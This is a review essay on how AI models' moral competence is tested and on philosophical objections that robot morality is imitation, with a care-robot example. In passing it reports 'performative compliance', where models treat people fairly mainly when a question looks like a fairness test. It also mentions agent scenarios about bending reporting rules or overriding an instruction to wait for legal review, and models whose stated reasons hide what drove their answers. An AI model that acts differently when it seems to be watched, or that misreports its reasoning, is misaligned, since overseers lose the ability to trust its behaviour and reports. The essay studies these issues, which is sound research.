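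Researchers don't agree on what they are testing for. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* points out that benchmarks use different definitions of moral competence and so reach different conclusions. Hendy, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, for example, define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. A robot could do that without responding to the considerations behind the principles, so it might meet their definition but not Haas and colleagues'.

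### Marking answers against a rubric

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, object that most evaluations focus on whether a model's judgements match people's. *MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu, Lee and colleagues, is the most ambitious attempt to score models' reasoning instead. In 59% of its 1,000 dilemmas, the model advises a person. In the rest, it has to act on its own, for example as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

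The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write a rubric for each dilemma, and a second expert reviewed every rubric. Each rubric lists at least 20 criteria for marking an answer, weighted from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). An answer gets 100 if it meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones, and 0 if it does the reverse. In effect, the score is the share of the total weight that the answer gets right. A very short rubric for the care robot might look like this.

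| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Weight earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices that the patient understands what the tablet is for | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Mentions that the tablet may be making her dizzy | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Weighs her right to refuse against the risk of a missed dose | +3 | No | 0 |
| Suggests asking the doctor about a different drug | +1 | Yes | 1 |
| Recommends hiding the tablet in her food | −3 | No | 3 |

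This answer earns 9 of the 12 available points (75%) without doing the hardest part, which is to weigh her refusal against the risk.

Another AI model does the marking because there are more than 23,000 criteria. Its verdicts match those of human experts reasonably well but far from perfectly, so small differences between models' scores don't mean much.

The researchers mainly graded models' thinking traces, the text a model generates before its final answer. The table shows how often 14 models met each type of criterion.

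| Type of criterion | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies what is morally relevant | 52.7% | 32.1% | 69.1% |
| Reasons clearly | 53.6% | 32.1% | 71.0% |
| Weighs considerations against each other | 47.9% | 26.9% | 65.1% |
| Gives helpful guidance | 50.1% | 27.0% | 71.1% |
| Avoids harmful advice | 81.1% | 72.0% | 85.5% |

Models did best at avoiding harmful advice, which is probably the easiest criterion to meet, since an answer can often meet it by leaving something out. They did worst at weighing considerations, and their scores were almost unrelated to their scores in mathematics or coding. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that the cleverest model is the best at deciding how to respond to a refusal.

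The traces are an unreliable basis for ranking models, though, because companies such as OpenAI tend to publish only summaries, which may leave out some of the model's reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces came last for weighing considerations, but the model came first, with 75.1%, when Zhu and Lazar re-marked the final answers of 13 models against the same rubrics.

### What a list of considerations can show

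Zhu and Lazar argue that even the marks for final answers make models look worse than they are. The experts had tried to list everything a good analysis should cover, while the models wrote ordinary answers, which tend to follow one line of thought. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics, as the experts had. The AI judge then checked how many of the experts' criteria appeared in each model's rubric, matching them by moral point rather than wording. The table gives results for the same 100 dilemmas.

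| Model | Human criteria captured by its rubric | Score for its open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The large models have information about most of what the experts considered relevant, so a point missing from an open answer doesn't show that the model lacked that information. More surprisingly, the small model LLaMA 3.1 8B captured slightly more of the human criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its open answers scored 18 points lower.

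One explanation is that even small models have absorbed a lot of moral knowledge from their training, as Zhu and Lazar believe. Another is that listing considerations is easy. Most dilemmas involve somebody's autonomy, somebody's safety and some uncertainty, so a fairly generic list will match many of the experts' points. Researchers could measure this effect by scoring a model's list against the human rubric for a different dilemma. If a list about heart tablets met most of the criteria for a case about exam cheating, a high score would be weak evidence that the model understood either case.

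Zhu and Lazar divide moral reasoning into four steps: identifying relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending a suitable action. A model's list of moral considerations is evidence of only the first two steps. For example, a care robot could list a patient's right to refuse medication, give that right no weight, and hide the tablet in her food.

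In a sample of 100 dilemmas, the models' rubrics also contained 5,748 considerations that the experts' lacked, while the experts' contained 2,542 that the models' lacked. More than two-fifths of the models' additions concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way, so the totals don't show that the models had twice as much moral insight. On consequences, harms and benefits, the experts contributed slightly more unique points than the models (917 against 878).

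Zhu and Lazar also argue that the experts broke the benchmark's own rules. Each criterion was supposed to reflect what most good answers would include, but GPT-5.4 classified 44% of them as too specific. Such a criterion might require an answer to say both that hiding the tablet is disrespectful and that it would damage the patient's trust in her nurse, so an answer that made only the first point would get no credit. GPT-5.4 proposed more general wording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed it. Under the new rubrics, the 13 models' average score rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

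Two of the models under test had helped to rewrite the exam. There is little sign that they favoured themselves, because every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points. A bigger problem is that the new exam hardly separates strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%. The small model may reason about morality almost as well, but it seems more likely that the general criteria are easy to meet. Zhu and Lazar accept that rubrics can't be used to check whether an argument is logically valid or supports its recommendation.

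The reply convincingly criticises MoReBench, but it is weaker evidence that models reason well, since they could still reason poorly even if the benchmark tested them unfairly.

### Adding details that shouldn't matter

Researchers can change morally irrelevant details of a question and check whether the model's answer changes, which doesn't require them to agree on the right answer. Zhu and Lazar report that Shaw and colleagues (2026) added emotional but irrelevant material to moral questions and found that it could shift models' judgements by more than 30%, even when the right answer was fairly clear. With the care robot, a patient might chat about her neighbour's funeral before refusing her tablet, and the robot should respond to the refusal as it would have without the story.

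Kilov and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they used the same emotional stories to test moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. Eight models, all from 2026, listed those features for 1,000 short cases. The models then repeated the task with a story placed before the case, irrelevant details added to it, or an unrelated chat earlier in the conversation.

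To compare the lists without a human or AI judge, Kilov and colleagues used a program that turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They measured how closely two vectors point in the same direction with cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the dot product of the two vectors, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. Identical texts score 1. Lists from unrelated cases scored 0.61 on average, so the researchers used roughly that value as the floor, adjusted for each model. With the distractions added, the models' average scores were between 0.80 and 0.86. The number of features they listed often changed, but the content stayed similar. A much weaker model, with half a billion parameters, scored near the floor in several conditions, which shows that the method can detect failure.

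The floor is a low bar, however. The program finds the closest match for each feature and then averages the scores, which can hide a serious omission. Suppose a robot's planner lists ten features of a case and then, after a distracting story, lists nine of them again but leaves out the patient's refusal. If the nine score 0.86 and the refusal scores 0.61, the average is

(9 × 0.86 + 0.61) / 10 = 0.835

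That score is typical of the models in the study, though the robot has missed the most important fact. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to detect some moral changes. They also point out that a model could score perfectly by giving the same bland list every time, so stability is necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Shaw and colleagues. Kilov and colleagues compared the considerations that models listed, while Shaw and colleagues looked at the models' judgements. A model could list the same considerations when the funeral is mentioned but weigh them differently. The models and cases also differed, so it's unclear whether newer models are less easily distracted or the new test is easier to pass.

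### Hiding who the person is

Language models may treat people fairly mainly when the question looks like a test of fairness. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, tested this with 100 everyday dilemmas, each with one option that was better for a particular person in the story. Models first chose an option without being told who the person was. They then chose again with the person's gender and race or religion either stated in a plain label, such as "Hispanic woman", or left to be worked out from a logic puzzle with clues like "A is not a woman" and "Exactly 2 people are Asian".

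Shafiei and colleagues counted how often a model that had originally favoured someone switched against them when given this information. On average, this happened in 10.3% of cases when the information came as a label and 14.7% when it came as a puzzle, a rise of 4.4 percentage points. Switches in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. The models nearly always solved the puzzles correctly, so the pattern wasn't simply due to errors in identifying the person. Shafiei and colleagues call it performative compliance.

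They call these switches harmful decisions, but a decision against someone's interests isn't always wrong. If the person in the story has stolen from a friend, reporting the theft harms the thief but may still be right. The switches are troubling because the model changed its answer even though the person's conduct was the same.

It's also not certain that hiding the label caused the change. On average, every gender and racial group, including men and white people, did worse when models had to solve a puzzle, which looks more like a general effect of the puzzles than prejudice against particular groups. Shafiei and colleagues ran a control with a puzzle that had no demographic content, and concluded that solving puzzles explains most of the change in small models, while the missing label explains it in the leading ones. The leading models changed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash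 shifted by about four points, and GPT-4o treated people slightly better when it had to work out who they were.

A hospital would still have good reason to run a test like this. A care robot picks up that a patient is a Hispanic woman from her name, her accent and the photographs on her wall, without being told before each visit.

### Whether models rank moral values

If a model really weighs moral values against each other, its choices should fit some ranking of them. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how the choices might not fit one, using an example in which a model must choose between three military targets that are equally useful to destroy. Striking target A would make civilians watch soldiers die, which violates care for people's feelings. Striking target B would destroy an ally's tank, which violates loyalty. Striking target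 C would destroy a temple, which violates sanctity.

Suppose the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Each judgement may sound reasonable, and the model may defend it eloquently, but no ranking fits all three, because A would have to be both worse and less bad than C. If all three targets were available, the model could not pick the least bad one, since it judges each one worse than another. Choices that avoid such cycles are transitive.

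Wasson and colleagues gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongs and had them say which was worse. The wrongs violated seven principles, which makes 21 pairs, and the researchers repeated these at six levels of severity and in both orders. That produced 12 sets of choices for each model. Because a model gives each possible answer a probability, the researchers used three standards:

- A single ranking fits if the model favours the answer it predicts at least half the time for every pair.
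- A single ranking fits firmly if the model favours that answer at least 90% of the time.
- A mixture of rankings fits if the model could be using different rankings on different occasions.

The last standard is useful because a model might reasonably draw on several moral outlooks. If it used the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it would judge A worse than B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B worse than C and C worse than A. Its overall choices would form a cycle, although each ranking is perfectly coherent. But any one ranking can agree with at most two of those three judgements, so a mixture must satisfy

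P(A worse than B) + P(B worse than C) + P(C worse than A) ≤ 2

A model that made each judgement 90% of the time would have a total of 2.7, which no mixture of rankings could produce.

A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets. It fitted only 8 of them firmly, six of which were GPT-5.2's, and a mixture of rankings fitted 13. Wasson and colleagues consider this a poor result, but the models' choices were far from random. Tossing a coin for each of the 21 pairs would produce a single ranking only about 0.24% of the time (7!/2²¹).

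The effect of order is more worrying. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping which wrong came first changed the model's ranking or whether it had one. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs, but as the second least bad when the order was reversed. A care robot with this flaw might rank frightening a patient as worse than deceiving her, or the opposite, depending on which option its planner listed first.

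Averaging hid these problems. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across all 12 sets, four of the five models seemed to have a sensible ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. But none of these rankings matched the model's choices in any individual set. Many studies report only such averages, even though patients are affected by a robot's individual decisions.

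The researchers needed the probabilities of the first word of each answer, so they had to turn off the models' ability to reason before answering. Models that reason first might do better. Even a perfectly consistent ranking wouldn't prove competence, since a model could consistently rank wrongs by the length of their descriptions.

### Whether stated reasons match choices

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models' choices in six classic dilemmas with the reasons they gave. In one dilemma, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. Other AI models sorted the answers into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment (stage 1) through following society's rules (stage 4) to universal principles (stage 6).

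About 86% of the models' answers were at stages 5 and 6, the highest stages, compared with roughly 20% for human adults. Overall, the models' reasons and choices matched fairly well, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 (a measure of association from 0 to 1). But some models, such as Llama 4 Scout and GPT-OSS-120B, often gave high-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues associated with lower stages. They call this moral decoupling. It was weakest in large models trained specifically for reasoning, such as DeepSeek R1.

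It is hard to know how serious the mismatch is, because Kohlberg's stages describe how people justify a choice. Somebody at any stage could conclude that Heinz should steal the drug or that he shouldn't, so assigning a stage to the choice is questionable. Kasat and colleagues also find it suspicious that models reason at much the same stage in every dilemma, because people vary. Yet most of the other tests reward consistency, and a care robot that respected universal principles in one situation and feared punishment in another would be more like a human without being better.

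A close match between a model's stated reasons and its choices wouldn't show that the reasons led to the choices, because a model can choose first and then compose a reason that fits. Kasat and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models' step-by-step explanations left out what had influenced their answers. A tester can learn more by removing the stated reason from the scenario and checking whether the choice changes. If the robot calls the nurse for a patient and cites her dizziness, then does the same for one who isn't dizzy and cites her age instead, dizziness probably wasn't its reason the first time.

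### Rewording a decision

In the test closest to a robot's work, Libert and colleagues had nine leading models act instead of comment. The models controlled simulated systems and had to make a single decision in each scenario. In one, the model monitors a factory with a chemical leak. It has been told to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause a harmful spill. In another, it could sell a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already said she can't afford one.

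Libert and colleagues regard both options in each basic scenario as defensible, so they don't mark a model down for choosing either. They look for four signs of a coherent policy, which are easy to apply to the care robot:

- Stability: it makes the same decision when someone rewords the situation without changing the facts.
- Monotonicity: as the danger increases, its decisions move in one direction. It doesn't call the nurse after one missed dose, ignore two, and call again after three.
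- Decisiveness: it doesn't call the nurse in half of a set of identical cases and stay silent in the other half.
- Pareto viability: it doesn't choose an option that is worse for everyone when a better one is available and permitted.

One study tested models on three scenarios, with five versions of each at five levels of seriousness, and ran each combination 100 times. No model had a coherent policy across all three scenarios, and doing well in one did not predict doing well in another. In the most extreme case, rewording a scenario changed how often a model took an action by 99 percentage points, from almost never to almost always.

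That is the largest shift, not a typical one, and three scenarios are too few to show how often such shifts occur. The fact that both options are defensible does not seem to excuse the shift, because a model with no clear preference would act about half the time under every wording. This model seemed to strongly favour one option each time, and the wording determined which one.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the stable lists that Kilov and colleagues found, unless models can describe a situation consistently but act on it inconsistently. If so, a hospital that tests only a robot planner's statements about a case could miss the failure that matters most to the patient.

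### Newer models and human beings

Progress on these tests has been uneven. On MoReBench's original rubrics, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.6%, lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models seem harder to distract when they list considerations, and GPT-5.2 ranked values much more firmly than the four other models in the same test. The most persistent weakness is sensitivity to wording, which still appears in leading models when they have to act. Companies have since released stronger models than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so these results may soon be out of date.

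People wouldn't pass all of the tests either. To check the rubrics in *MoReBench*, experts wrote the best answers they could to 30 of the dilemmas, with one group arguing for one conclusion and another for the opposite. Their answers averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, so the rubrics didn't favour either side, but both averages were far below full marks. A score of 70% is therefore not a bad one. This doesn't show that models reason better than philosophers, because the experts wrote only about 500 words each and longer answers tend to meet more criteria.

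Human moral judgements also shift with the order and wording of a question, as Wasson and colleagues acknowledge. They cite research in which people's moral choices were transitive, so people may do better than most models on transitivity, although that research pooled answers in a way that can hide inconsistency. Libert and colleagues' test would be hard to give to people, because nobody can face the same chemical leak a hundred times without remembering what they did before.

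It is fair to judge whether a model is unusually bad by comparing its failings with people's, but knowing that people also fail is less reassuring when the model controls robots. If a chain of care homes uses the same model with the same instructions, one badly chosen phrase could lead every robot to leave a patient alone when she needs help.

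## The objection that robot morality is imitation

Even if a care robot did well in written tests, in simulations and during a year on the ward, someone could still object that it only imitates a good carer. The objection might mean that the robot copies patterns from human writing, that it manipulates symbols without understanding them, or that it has nothing at stake in what it does. Each claim needs different evidence, and a person could accept one and reject the others.

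The objection deserves attention partly because fluent language easily impresses people. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind behind words on too little evidence, much as people see faces in clouds. They note that Descartes considered the appropriate use of words in endlessly varied circumstances the only reliable outward sign of thought. That test was sensible when only people could use words this way. Freire and colleagues recommend separating what a system does from the capacities behind it and examining those capacities one at a time. They don't conclude that it is always wrong to credit a machine with psychological capacities.

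### Copying patterns from human writing

The claim about copying is the most natural one to make about a language model:

1. A language model's moral answers reproduce patterns in the human writing it learned from.
2. Something that only reproduces patterns in other people's moral answers is not responding to moral reasons.
3. Therefore, a robot whose decisions come from a language model is not responding to moral reasons.

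"Reproducing patterns" could mean repeating stored answers. The second premise is then plausible, but the first is false whenever the model deals sensibly with a case that nobody has written about. The phrase could also mean applying a general consideration learned from many examples, such as that a competent patient's refusal counts against treating her. The first premise is then probably true, but the second is doubtful, because applying general considerations to new cases is a large part of responding to reasons.

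Behavioural tests can help to show which of these a model is doing, so researchers want adversarial tests with unfamiliar cases. A developer can also search the training data for near-copies of the model's answers. Suppose the care robot refuses to hide a tablet in a patient's porridge, but agrees to crush one into the porridge of a patient who asks for this because she can't swallow tablets. If nothing like the second case was in its training data, the robot has done more than repeat an answer.

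This reply has limits, because testers can rarely be sure that a case is new to a model that has learned from so much text. The robot may also have reacted to a superficial feature, such as the word "asked", that happened to change along with the relevant one. Even real flexibility isn't evidence of good motives, since con artists also adapt to new cases.

Another reply is that children learn morality partly by imitation. They say sorry because a parent told them to, long before they understand why. If blame is a kind of training, as Gogoshin holds, something similar continues into adulthood. This reply is a version of Sullins's point that our upbringing doesn't stop us from being moral agents.

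That is right, but it shows only that moral agency can begin with imitation. A girl who apologises on her father's orders isn't yet apologising for the right reason. Later she may apologise without prompting, or decide that her father was wrong about who deserved an apology. Anyone who compares the robot to her needs evidence that the robot has also moved beyond copying. Gogoshin thinks that social conditioning can even hinder full moral autonomy, and doesn't consider it a realistic goal for robots to have such autonomy.

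Evidence that works for people may also fail for machines. In *Psychopathic Killer Robots!*, Novelli proposes that competent use of moral language would be some evidence that a machine has feelings, because psychopaths, who lack some of the usual feelings, misuse moral words. One prisoner said that he felt remorse for a murder, then added that he didn't "feel bad inside about it". An early Google chatbot did even worse, replying "the fact that you have a child" when someone asked it what was immoral.

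Current language models seldom make such mistakes, but this is poor evidence that they have feelings. People normally learn moral words while having the feelings that go with them, so someone who misuses the words may lack the feelings. A language model learns from the writing of people who had the feelings, so it could use the words correctly without having any itself.

### A machine that looks everything up

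In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes an imaginary machine that converses sensibly without thinking. Its programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side replies sensibly. To keep those replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the person answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.

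The list would be absurdly long. Block supposes, for illustration, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The number of possible conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Novelli cites a calculation by Stuart Shieber that even if the whole universe were used for storage, the machine could be sure of keeping up a conversation for only about 37 seconds. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, namely the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

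If experienced nurses wrote such a list for a care robot, the robot would give an excellent answer to a patient who refused her tablet, because a nurse had chosen that answer for exactly that conversation. A human carer might say the same words because she had thought about the refusal. The same behaviour can therefore have different causes, and here only the human carer shows moral competence. This is a problem for Bohn's view that passing a Moral Turing Test is sufficient for acting morally, at least if acting morally means acting for moral reasons.

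Block doesn't think a machine has to work like a human brain to be intelligent. He imagines Martians who behave like us but process information quite differently, and says it would be chauvinistic to deny that they are intelligent. He also thinks that if programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own rather than theirs.

Behaviour may still be good evidence in practice. Nobody could build the full list of possible conversations, so a machine that copes with long and varied ones must be doing something other than looking them up whole. A language model small enough to run on real computers has to generalise somehow.

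A partial list is a more realistic worry. Block suggests combining a smaller store of conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it gave one of its stock replies about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program privately. A care robot that stored responses for common cases and used such tricks for the rest might do well in a short test.

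*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If so, a good enough behavioural test might show that the machine isn't intelligent. One obvious test is to keep talking after the hour is up, although Block answers that people can't talk for ever either.

### Symbols without understanding

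Block's machine lacks intelligence because of the way it works. Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that no program could produce understanding by itself, however it worked. His main example was a program from Yale that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, the program could answer that he didn't eat it.

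Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules and passes symbols back. Unknown to him, the people outside are asking questions about a story, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle says he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program that answers such questions, yet he understands no Chinese.

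He wasn't writing about ethics, but his argument, known as the Chinese Room, extends to it easily:

1. A computer that runs a program manipulates symbols by their form alone.
2. A person could do the same without understanding what the symbols mean.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding.
4. Acting for moral reasons requires understanding.
5. Therefore, running the right program is not enough to make a robot act for moral reasons.

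Searle regards brains as machines of a kind, and he allows that an artificial machine could also think if it had the brain's power to cause understanding. But he denies that cameras and motors would supply that power. In a care robot's version of the room, Searle would receive some symbols from a camera pointed at the patient, and some of the symbols he sent back would move the gripper. He could refuse to hide her tablet without knowing that there was a patient or a tablet.

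The best-known response is the systems reply, which is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does, including the rules and his notes. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer isn't decisive. Someone could memorise the steps of a chess program written entirely in numbers and use them to produce excellent moves without realising that they had anything to do with chess. The procedure could still be a way of playing chess. Likewise, the procedure Searle carries out may involve understanding even though he doesn't know Chinese. But Searle also fairly complains that the systems reply credits the system with understanding only because its answers are good, so it leaves understanding possible without giving evidence of it.

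Novelli doubts whether our intuitions about such cases are worth much. In another version, Searle has the man operate water pipes connected like the neurons of a Chinese speaker's brain. Novelli estimates that a system of ordinary pipes would be about the size of Great Britain, and that the water would have to travel at over 600 times the speed of light. Novelli's own figures don't support that speed. Scaling up a nerve signal of 100 metres per second two million times gives about two-thirds of the speed of light, which is still impossible for water. The room is just as hard to imagine accurately. If each word of a reply took a hundred billion calculations, and the man did one per second, he would need over 3,000 years per word. Searle could still say that slowness has nothing to do with meaning, so these numbers weaken his appeal to intuition without refuting his argument.

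No behavioural test could settle whether a robot's morality is imitation, because the answers given by the man in Searle's Chinese room are by definition as good as a Chinese speaker's. Searle admits that if a robot behaved enough like us, it would be rational to credit it with a mind until we learned that a program accounted for its behaviour. We already know that programs account for care robots' behaviour, so nothing a care robot did on the ward would persuade him that it had a mind. He may be right, but his argument can't help a hospital choose a robot, because it applies equally to one that comforts patients and one that bullies them.

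### Nothing at stake

A robot could understand every word a patient said and still not care what happened to her. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, draws on the work of the philosopher Raimond Gaita to develop a version of this worry. In Sparrow's main example, Adam's father is in a coma. Doctors could probably keep him alive for another ten years, in poorer health, or they could let him die and use his organs to save three people. Adam follows the advice of a phone app that accurately predicts what a panel of ethicists would recommend, and he sleeps well that night.

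Sparrow calls this a caricature of moral reasoning. It is fine to let an app calculate a mortgage or a mechanic diagnose a faulty engine, because any competent person could solve those problems for us. But Adam's decision about his father is his own to make. If he later regrets it, he will feel remorse for his own decision and can't take comfort in having used a reliable app.

Sparrow then argues that nothing is a machine's own decision in this sense:

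1. To act morally, an agent must face a decision as its own, so that it could feel remorse for getting it wrong.
2. We can make sense of remorse only in a being whose life guilt could blight, and whose face and body could show whether the remorse was real.
3. Robots don't have such lives, faces or bodies.
4. Therefore, robots cannot act morally.

He thinks that machines also lack moral authority, which people earn through the lives they have led. A remark that is profound when a wise person makes it can be banal when printed on a tea towel. When a widowed nurse tells a patient that grief gets easier, she offers something that a robot can't offer by saying the same sentence.

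The story about Adam shows that he can't hand his responsibility over to an app, but the argument needs the stronger conclusion that a machine could never have any responsibility of its own. Semler would reject the first premise, because she thinks a robot could deserve praise for acting on the right reason even if it felt nothing. Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, agrees with Sparrow that ethics is too complex for us to assume that moral machines are possible, but challenges some of his premises and is cautiously optimistic.

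Having something at stake can also make people behave worse. A nurse who dreads blame may call the doctor too often or hide a medication error. A robot with nothing to lose has no such motive, unless its training rewarded it for appearing to do well. Sparrow could accept this, because he agrees that machines' choices can have better or worse consequences. He denies only that these choices are moral achievements of the machine.

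He also says no amount of output from a machine could remove the doubt about whether it reflects what is going on inside, so a moving apology from the care robot would prove nothing. He allows that machines might overcome this doubt through their bodily expressions and their place beside us in daily life, but he suspects that by then we might not call them machines. No test a hospital could run would therefore refute his claim, though decades of living with such machines might.

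It's hard to see why a robot's facial expressions should count for more than its words, since the robot produces both. Drawing on Wittgenstein, Sparrow answers that we normally see that a friend is sad rather than infer it from evidence about her face, and doubt it only in special circumstances, such as at the theatre. This is a good description of how we treat people, but it doesn't settle whether we should treat a robot's sad face like a friend's or like an actor's.

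### Whether behaviour is all the evidence we have

The most common answer to all three claims is that we never observe other people's minds either. Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, develops this into a theory he calls ethical behaviourism. He argues that if a robot consistently behaves much like a being we agree has moral status, we should give the robot the same status. For example, if being able to feel pain gives an animal moral status, a robot that consistently behaves as though it is in pain should have that status too.

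Danaher accepts that consciousness, rather than behaviour, may be what ultimately matters, but he thinks behaviour is enough to justify believing that something is conscious, because we have no better evidence. When a reviewer asked about a *confirmed* zombie, he replied that nobody could ever have strong enough evidence that something was one. Searle answers arguments of this kind by saying that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say that they understand, not how we know that they do.

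Danaher's argument concerns moral patients, and applying it to moral agents takes a further step. The consequences of a mistake are different. We may waste some kindness on a robot if we wrongly treat it as a moral patient, but wrongly treating it as a moral agent may lead us to give it decisions it shouldn't make, or to let its manufacturer escape blame for them.

*Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020), a critique, argues that the theory is strongest when it relies on inference to the best explanation, which means believing whatever would best explain the evidence. This helps explain why the same behaviour may be better evidence about a person than about a robot. When a nurse speaks kindly to a frightened patient, the best explanation is usually that she cares, because she has a body and brain like ours and grew up among people as we did. When a robot says the same words, the explanation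 may be that its model has learned how kind people talk. Searle makes the related point that we credit dogs and monkeys with minds partly because of how they behave and partly because they are made of the same kind of stuff as us.

The robot's training makes imitation a serious rival explanation for its good answers, although it doesn't prove that the robot lacks moral reasons. Showing that the robot has such reasons therefore takes more evidence than it would for a nurse.

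### Looking inside the robot

Some of that evidence could come from inside the machine. Danaher defines "behaviour" broadly enough to include the observable workings of a brain, so an ethical behaviourist can examine a robot's workings without inconsistency. On this definition, Block's machine doesn't behave like Aunt Bertha, because anyone who opened it would find a list of stored replies.

With a language model, researchers have to examine the numbers it computes between receiving a question and answering it, which is known as interpretability. An engineer could look for a pattern in those numbers that appears whenever a patient has refused treatment, then suppress it without changing the patient's words. If the robot became willing to hide the patient's tablet, the pattern was probably part of why it had refused before. This would be better evidence than the robot's own explanation, because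 models' explanations can leave out what influenced their answers.

Such an experiment could go wrong in several ways:

- The pattern might be present without affecting the decision, which is why the engineer has to change it and not merely find it.
- The engineer might mislabel it. A pattern that appears when patients refuse might really track whether they are upset.
- Suppressing it might disrupt many other things, so that the robot's new answer shows only that the engineer has damaged the model.
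- A result about tablets might not hold for baths.

As Danaher points out, neuroscientists learn which brain activity goes with pleasure by asking people in a scanner what they are feeling. This kind of check is much weaker for language models, because when an engineer asks a model what it is weighing, the answer is more text of the kind whose reliability is already in doubt.

Evidence about a robot's internal processing mainly helps test the claim that it is copying. Such evidence could show that the robot had retrieved an answer, or that the patient's refusal and the medical risk had each affected its decision. It would not persuade Searle, who would see the processing as more symbols that mean nothing to the machine. It would not satisfy Sparrow either, because a robot could weigh a refusal perfectly without the decision mattering to it.

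### Two robots with the same answer

Suppose two care robots each have a patient who refuses her heart tablet because it makes her dizzy. Both reply, "That's your decision. Shall I ask the doctor whether a different drug would suit you better?" One found this reply in a large collection of cases written by experienced nurses. The other represented the patient's refusal, her dizziness and the risk of a missed dose, and chose the reply by weighing them. The two robots would probably behave differently in some later situations.

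| Later situation | Robot that retrieves | Robot that weighs |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses again for the same reason | Gives the same good answer | Gives the same good answer |
| She is dizzy and mentions taking a tablet from an old box | Finds the case about dizziness and offers to ask about another drug | Sees that she may have taken a double dose and calls the nurse |
| A nurse says it should have asked whether she had fallen | Asks next time a patient refuses a tablet because of dizziness | Asks whenever a patient is dizzy |
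| Her son suggests hiding the tablet in yoghurt, when the stored case is about porridge | May find no close match | Refuses for the same reason as before |

The retrieving robot would do better with a larger collection, and the weighing robot would do worse if it weighed considerations badly. In ordinary cases, a good nurse's stored answer may well be better than one the machine works out itself, and staff can read the collection in advance. A hospital might therefore reasonably choose retrieval for a narrow job and have the robot call a person whenever it finds no close match.

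If both robots give the same good answer, the patient is equally well served, but the difference between the robots affects who deserves the credit. Credit for the retrieving robot's answer belongs to the nurse who wrote it, just as Block's programmers might praise a colleague for a pun their machine produced. If the answer is bad, the blame goes to that nurse, or to whoever put it in the collection or chose to rely on it. The weighing robot may itself deserve some of the credit or blame, but only if weighing reasons this way is enough for moral agency, or the robot has whatever else is necessary. Searle and Sparrow would give it no more credit than the retrieving robot.

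Understanding in Searle's sense would make no difference to conduct, since he stipulates that a system without it could give all the same answers. Remorse might, because a nurse who feels it may apologise, check on the patient more often and take more care the next morning. Engineers could build either robot to do all of this, and the patient would be just as safe, but she might still want to know whether anyone was sorry. On Sparrow's view, she should look to the people who designed the robot or chose to use it.
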